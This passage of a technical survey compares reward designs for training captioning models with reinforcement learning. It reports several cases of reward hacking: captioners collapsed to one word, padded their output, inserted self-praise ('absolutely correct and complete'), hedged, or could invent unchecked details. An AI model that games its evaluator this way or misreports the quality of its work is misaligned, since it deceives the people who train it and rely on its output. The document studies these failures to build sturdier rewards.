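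A higher limit would solve only part of the problem, because the encoder would still turn the whole text into one vector. One wrong colour among fifty correct details probably moves that vector very little, which may be why Gandhi and colleagues' models missed more wrong attributes in more detailed captions. SPECS, a 2025 score built on a version of CLIP for longer texts, is meant to fix this by training the encoder on individual details. *RubiCap* (Huang, Salekin and colleagues, 2026) used SPECS to evaluate long captions, but not to train a captioner.

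CLIP rewards are still in use. Li and colleagues trained on L-CLIPScore in 2025, and a plain CLIP reward improved all three multimodal models in Jia and colleagues' 2026 Re3Cap experiments. But several groups now build the reward from language models that can process the whole caption.

### Rewards relative to a group

These groups all train with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). The captioner samples several captions of one image, a scorer gives each a reward $r_i$, and the advantage of caption $i$ is

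$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

The group's mean reward replaces the greedy caption's reward, which is the baseline in self-critical training. Four captions with rewards of 0.50, 0.75, 0.75 and 1.00 get advantages of −1.4, 0, 0 and 1.4. GRPO also limits the size of each update, as PPO does.

Dividing by the standard deviation also means that rewards of 0.74, 0.75, 0.75 and 0.76 lead to the same advantages as the four above. When the captions are nearly equal in quality, tiny scoring errors can therefore decide what the captioner learns.

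### Answering questions from the caption alone

Xing, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *CapRL*, defined a good caption as one that lets a reader who can't see the image answer questions about it. If the question is what colour the frisbee is, a caption that mentions a red frisbee contains the answer. The method works like this:

1. A large vision-language model, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, writes five multiple-choice questions about each image.
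2. A smaller model answers each question four times with the image and four times without it. The researchers keep questions that it usually gets right with the image and usually gets wrong without it. About 75,000 images remain.
3. The captioner, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, samples a group of captions. It never sees the questions.
4. A text-only language model with 3 billion parameters reads one caption and answers questions about the image. The program shuffles the answer options each time, because the model tends to favour certain positions.
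5. The share of correct answers is the caption's reward. GRPO then updates the captioner, with a KL penalty.

The filter in step 2 removes questions that the model can answer without the image, because any caption, however bad, would earn the reward on them. Training on the rejected questions lowered the average test score by 1.1 points. Using four answers per caption instead of one raised the average from 47.3 to 48.4.

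Training with one question per image raised the average across five benchmarks from 40.6 to 48.0, and using three questions raised it only slightly further, to 48.5. One question probably works nearly as well as three because the captioner can't know what the question will be, so it has to describe whatever someone might ask about.

Xing and colleagues tested the captions with Prism, a framework in which a text-only model answers benchmark questions from the caption. The table shows the percentage of correct answers and includes two captioners trained on a judge's overall caption score.

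| Captioner | Reward | Charts (ChartQA) | Infographics (InfoVQA) | General images (MMStar) | Average of 11 benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | None | 65.6 | 40.2 | 46.4 | 39.9 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | UnifiedReward's score | 54.9 | 33.6 | 45.4 | 38.4 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | Qwen2.5-VL-3B's score | 71.4 | 49.3 | 47.7 | 42.5 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | CapRL | 80.5 | 64.8 | 55.0 | 48.3 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | None | 80.2 | 60.8 | 55.0 | 48.3 |

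On Prism, a captioner with 3 billion parameters matched one with 72 billion. But Prism's task is almost the same as the one used for the reward, and the model that answers its questions is a fine-tuned version of the model that answered questions during training. Using CLIP to test a captioner trained on a CLIP reward has the same weakness.

Two other results are more independent. Xing and colleagues used CapRL to recaption the images in two existing datasets, then trained new vision-language models on these captions. Models trained on CapRL's captions averaged 58.7 on 12 benchmarks, against 56.7 for models trained on ShareGPT4V's original captions of the same images. For DenseFusion's images, the averages were 59.9 and 57.1. Huang and colleagues used GPT-4.1 to compare CapRL's captions with those of the untrained Qwen2.5-VL-3B. GPT-4.1 chose CapRL's for 59.4% of images from PixMoCap, a dataset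 with expert descriptions, but for only 45.4% of images from DenseFusion. CapRL's captions evidently contain more usable information, but they aren't always better descriptions.

### How captioners gamed the judges

A simpler way to score a paragraph is to have a vision-language model rate it. Xing and colleagues tried this with two judges, and their captioners learned to game them in opposite ways.

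When UnifiedReward, a model trained to score images and texts, was the judge, the captions got shorter until the captioner wrote only ":description". Xing and colleagues attribute this to the judge's training data, which included many captions from text-to-image datasets. These captions are usually short and mention only the main objects. The scores in the table must come from before the final collapse, because 54.9% of the chart questions could not be answered correctly from the word "description" alone.

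Qwen2.5-VL-3B, used as the judge, favored long captions. The captioner trained on its rewards padded descriptions with text that had little to do with the image and repeatedly stated that the caption was of high quality. These captions still supported more correct answers than the untrained captioner's.

Huang and colleagues found self-praising captions when they trained with a larger judge, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which rated captions from 0 to 10. In one version of the reward, the judge also received a reference caption. Captioners with 2 and 3 billion parameters eventually learned to write sentences like "This image description is absolutely correct and complete" for most test images, while hardly describing the images at all. GPT-4.1 preferred the 3B captioner's output to that of its untrained version in 7.8% of cases.

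The same reward worked well for a 7B captioner, which won 67.2% of comparisons with its untrained version. The 3B captioner also did well, winning 64.0%, when the judge did not see a reference. So training on a judge's overall score doesn't always lead to gaming, but small changes in the set-up can determine whether it does.

Huang and colleagues found that CapRL's captions often end with a self-praising claim to provide "a pure text model with sufficient information" to answer any question about the image. This claim adds no information about the image, so it can't help answer those questions. Like the stray "motion" in Cho and colleagues' captions, it may have spread by appearing in captions that earned a high reward.

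### Length and video in CapRL++

Question answering also rewards length, because every extra detail might answer a question. *CapRL++* (Yang, Xing and colleagues, 2026) extended the method to video, and captions kept getting longer during training. Eventually, more than 30% of them were cut off at the length limit. Much of the added text was redundant.

Their remedy is a second reward, based on length. It is 1 for captions of up to 2,048 tokens, then falls linearly to 0 at 3,072 tokens. This kept caption length stable with about the same test results, and sped up caption generation during training by about 9%. The length reward still doesn't favour shorter captions below 2,048 tokens, which is well over a thousand words.

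Video captions also need to include when events happen. Yang and colleagues added questions about the time and order of events, and a small reward for the format of timestamps. Half of this reward is the share of timestamps that are valid (for example, the end must not come before the start). The other half requires the timestamps to be in chronological order. A program checks both without using the video, so a captioner could earn this reward with invented times, and only the questions about time can expose the errors.

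The captioner, Qwen3-VL-4B, trained on images first and then on about 20,000 short videos. Its average in the video version of Prism rose from 41.2 to 47.5, above the 46.0 of a model with 235 billion parameters. A comparison run with Qwen3-VL as a judge achieved more than half of that gain, reaching 44.7, so newer judges may be harder to game than the ones Xing and colleagues used.

Two other evaluations suggest that the question reward improves coverage much more than truth. On a test of image captions, coverage rose from 59.3 to 73.7 and factuality only from 79.3 to 80.5. The 72B model was less complete, at 69.7, but more factual, at 83.8. For video, a language model compared the captions with detailed references:

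| Test | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Dream-1K | 33.4 → 45.4 | 89.4 → 82.3 |
| CaReBench, actions | 23.9 → 40.6 | 81.5 → 70.5 |
| CaReBench, objects | 29.9 → 54.8 | 80.3 → 70.6 |

The share of object details that the judge did not accept rose from about 20% to 29%. Yang and colleagues attribute this partly to correct details that the references lack and partly to more hallucinations. The design makes the second explanation plausible, because a false detail lowers the reward only if it leads to a wrong answer. For example, the captioner can invent the colour of the curtains without penalty if no question is about them.

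### Checking a caption against a rubric

Huang and colleagues replaced the questions with a checklist for each image. They call the checklist a rubric and the method RubiCap. They prepare the rubrics once, before reinforcement learning:

1. Five vision-language models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, describe the image, and so does the captioner that is about to be trained.
2. Gemini 2.5 Pro looks at the image and all six captions. It treats a detail as correct if at least three of the five models mention it.
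3. It then lists what the captioner missed or got wrong, and turns each failure into a criterion that a caption either meets or fails. For a picture of a cake, one criterion is that the caption must give the inscription, "24 CARROT CAKE".
4. Each criterion gets a weight of 3 for a critical failure, such as a wrong main subject, 2 for an important gap and 1 for a minor flaw.

During training, a text-only model with 7 billion parameters checks each new caption against the criteria. With $y_m = 1$ if the caption meets criterion $m$ and 0 otherwise, the reward is

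$$G = \frac{\sum_m w_m\, y_m}{\sum_m w_m}$$

A caption that meets the criteria with weights 3 and 1 but fails one with weight 2 gets 4/6, or 0.67. Self-praise earns nothing, because it gives the checker no information about what is written on the cake.

The next table compares rewards for the same 3B captioner on PixMoCap images. GPT-4.1 chose between each trained captioner and the untrained one, and SPECS scored the captions separately.

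| Reward | Preferred to the untrained captioner | SPECS |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50.0% | 68.8 |
| Word overlap with a reference (ROUGE-L) | 54.0% | 71.2 |
| Judge's score | 64.0% | 69.7 |
| Judge's score, with a reference | 7.8% | 16.8 |
| Rubric | 68.6% | 69.5 |

SPECS detected the self-praising captioner. A caption's claims about itself don't raise a CLIP-type score, so such a score could be a useful check on a judge. But SPECS barely distinguished the other captioners, and it ranked the word-overlap reward first, though GPT-4.1 rated it the weakest of the useful rewards. SPECS also gave CapRL's captions a score of 0.00. Huang and colleagues describe this as a collapse, but those captions did better than RubiCap's on CAPTURE, which matches objects, attributes and relations with a reference. The zero therefore looks more like a technical failure, perhaps because the captions were too long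 for the encoder.

RubiCap's 7-billion-parameter captioner won 70.8% of comparisons with its untrained version and 67.4% with PixMoCap's expert descriptions. The untrained version had already won 54.0% against the expert descriptions. Recruited annotators also preferred RubiCap, which won 61% of comparisons with Qwen2.5-VL-72B, with ties counted as half, and 70% with a 32-billion-parameter model. However, annotators found the human descriptions more accurate at counting objects.

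Even with a limit of 100 words, the 7B captioner improved by 12 points on CaptionQA, which tests how many questions can be answered from a caption. So the captions weren't better merely because they were longer.

Huang and colleagues also tested variants of the reward, again with the 3B captioner. When trained on a fixed list of four general criteria, one of which forbade self-praise, the captioner won only 55.6% of comparisons, although the judge could see the image. It won 58.2% with rubrics written from one model's caption instead of five. Replacing the text-only checker with a vision-language model ten times as large barely changed the win rate (68.4% against 68.6%), so most of the reward's quality probably comes from the rubric. Weighting all criteria equally gave 64.0%, compared with 66.4% for the chosen weights. That gap may be noise, since the final design's score ranged from 66.4%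 to 69.0% in these comparisons.

The rubric's main weakness is probably that it stays fixed during training. It lists the mistakes that the captioner made before training, so a hallucination that appears later may not violate any criterion. The checker has instructions to fail captions with invented details, but it isn't given the image, so it can't distinguish an invented detail from a true one that the rubric omits. Writing new rubrics during training would help, but Huang and colleagues leave this for future work because of the cost. In a blind ranking by GPT-5.4, their captioner had the lowest hallucination penalty of the five sources compared, so the weakness did no obvious damage in a single pass over the data.

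### Comparing captions claim by claim

A stronger judge does not solve the problem of overall scores. *ClaimDiff-RL* trained a 32-billion-parameter captioner on ratings from 0 to 10 given by Gemini 3 Pro. The reward rose quickly and the captions became much shorter. They contained fewer hallucinations but left out more facts found in human descriptions of the same images. The effect was stronger when the judge did not see a reference caption.

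Ben-Kish and colleagues' fidelity reward had the same side effect, because the safest caption contains little information. The judge's instructions may have contributed too, because they were to penalise hallucinations more than omissions, with no indication of how much more. The judge was also instructed not to reward length.

*ClaimDiff-RL* proposes a reward that counts the two kinds of error separately. Gemini first writes a reference caption for each image. For each new caption, the judge, again Gemini, then does the following:

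1. It lists the differences between the new caption and the reference, such as the colour of an awning or the number of chairs.
2. For each difference, it looks at the image and decides whether the new caption, the reference, both or neither is right.
3. It notes the type and severity of each caption's error. False statements are the most severe, followed by omissions and then by problems of style. Their weights are 1.6, 1.25 and 1.

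Let $D$ be the number of differences, $E_A$ the total weight of the new caption's errors and $E_B$ that of the reference's. There are two versions of the reward:

$$R_{\text{relative}} = \frac12 - \frac12\cdot\frac{E_A-E_B}{1.6\,D} \qquad R_{\text{own errors}} = 1-\frac{E_A}{1.6\,D}$$

Suppose there are four differences. The new caption contains one false statement and one omission, so $E_A = 2.85$, and the reference contains one false statement, so $E_B = 1.6$. The relative reward is 0.40, and the reward based only on the new caption's errors is 0.55.

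The table gives results on Capability, a public test of detailed captions. The scores are F1 scores.

| Training | Average | Object counts | Spatial relations | Text in the image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation of Gemini's captions only | 69.5 | 44.1 | 57.9 | 95.4 |
| Overall score, without a reference | 65.8 | 31.1 | 55.6 | 91.5 |
| Overall score, with a reference | 67.9 | 37.0 | 57.2 | 93.8 |
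| Claims, own errors only | 69.3 | 45.6 | 59.0 | 93.0 |
| Claims, relative to the reference | 71.5 | 49.8 | 64.2 | 95.4 |

Object counts suffered most from the overall scores, plausibly because a captioner can avoid risk by writing "several chairs" instead of "five chairs". The relative reward improved the counts. It gives credit for beating the reference, which encourages the captioner to be specific.

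The weights control how cautious the captioner becomes. In a test on 160 images, captions averaged 2.18 hallucinations and 0.49 missing facts when all errors had equal weight. The chosen weights gave 1.60 and 0.76, and still more uneven weights gave 1.32 and 0.92. An overall score involves the same trade-off, but the judge's weighting of the errors isn't visible.

Captioners also gamed this reward by hedging, since a phrase like "possibly red" is hard to call false. The judge has instructions to treat hedging as an error when the image is clear, and the method also lowers the reward by about 10% for each hedge beyond one per 90 words. Without this penalty, captions contained 1.75 hedges per 100 words instead of 0.89.

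The formulas also let a captioner raise its reward by adding correct details without fixing its errors. In the example, four more correct details that the reference lacks would raise $D$ from 4 to 8 and the second reward from 0.55 to 0.78, even though the caption would still contain the same two errors. The paper reports no such padding in its results, but it lists repeating safe details as a trick that a captioner might still learn. It also reports that performance got worse after 200 training steps with every reward it tested, so all its results come from step 200.

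Gemini wrote the reference captions, supplied the reward and counted the errors in the test on 160 images. Three human experts reviewed about 300 of its labels and agreed with 87% of them. GPT-5.2 agreed with Gemini only moderately, with a rank correlation of 0.54 for hallucinations and 0.33 for missing facts. The correlation for hallucinations fell from 0.65 on captions from before reinforcement learning to about 0.45 on captions from after it. *ClaimDiff-RL* attributes the drop to subtler errors in better captions. But agreement would also drop if the captioner had learned to make errors that Gemini misses, and we can't tell from the correlations which explanation is right.

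SC-Captioner (2025) also breaks captions into parts. According to *ClaimDiff-RL*, a parser extracts objects, attributes and relations from the caption and a reference, and the reward depends on which of them the captioner adds or removes when it corrects its own caption. These fixed categories can miss a picture's lighting, style or text, which a judge can describe in its own words.

### Costs and blind spots

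The rewards differ greatly in the computation and fees they require. CLIP needs one pass through a small encoder per caption. CapRL needs a few short answers from a small language model. RubiCap's captions and rubrics for 50,000 images cost about $628 in commercial model fees, or 1.3 cents per image, and a small local model does the rest. Claim comparison is the most expensive, because a leading commercial model has to write a detailed analysis of every caption. One pass through 10,000 images with eight captions each requires 80,000 analyses.

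In the table below, the blind spots follow partly from how each reward works, while the last column contains only what researchers have observed.

| Reward | Depends most on | Likely blind spots | Observed gaming and side effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP similarity | CLIP's training data | Grammar, word order, text beyond the token limit | Repeated keywords, stock phrases, broken sentences |
| Judge's overall score | The judge's preferences | Omissions, if the judge mainly looks for errors | Very short captions, padding, self-praise, missing facts |
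| Answers to questions | The model that writes the questions | False details that no question touches | Excessive length, lower precision for video |
| Rubric | The five models and the rubric writer | New errors that appear during training | None reported |
| Claim comparison | The judge and the reference caption | Details that the reference omits | Hedging |

The evaluation shows the blind spot of claim comparison. Gemini found 1.52 hallucinations and 0.80 missing facts per caption when it had a human reference, but only 0.97 and 0.44 when it checked the same captions without one. The reference evidently helps the judge find errors.

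Unlike the contrastive rewards, none of these newer rewards compares an image with similar ones. A caption that answers many questions or meets a detailed rubric will usually be distinctive too, but the four papers' main results don't include retrieval. A captioner could give two similar kitchens long, correct and nearly identical descriptions and still earn a high reward for both.
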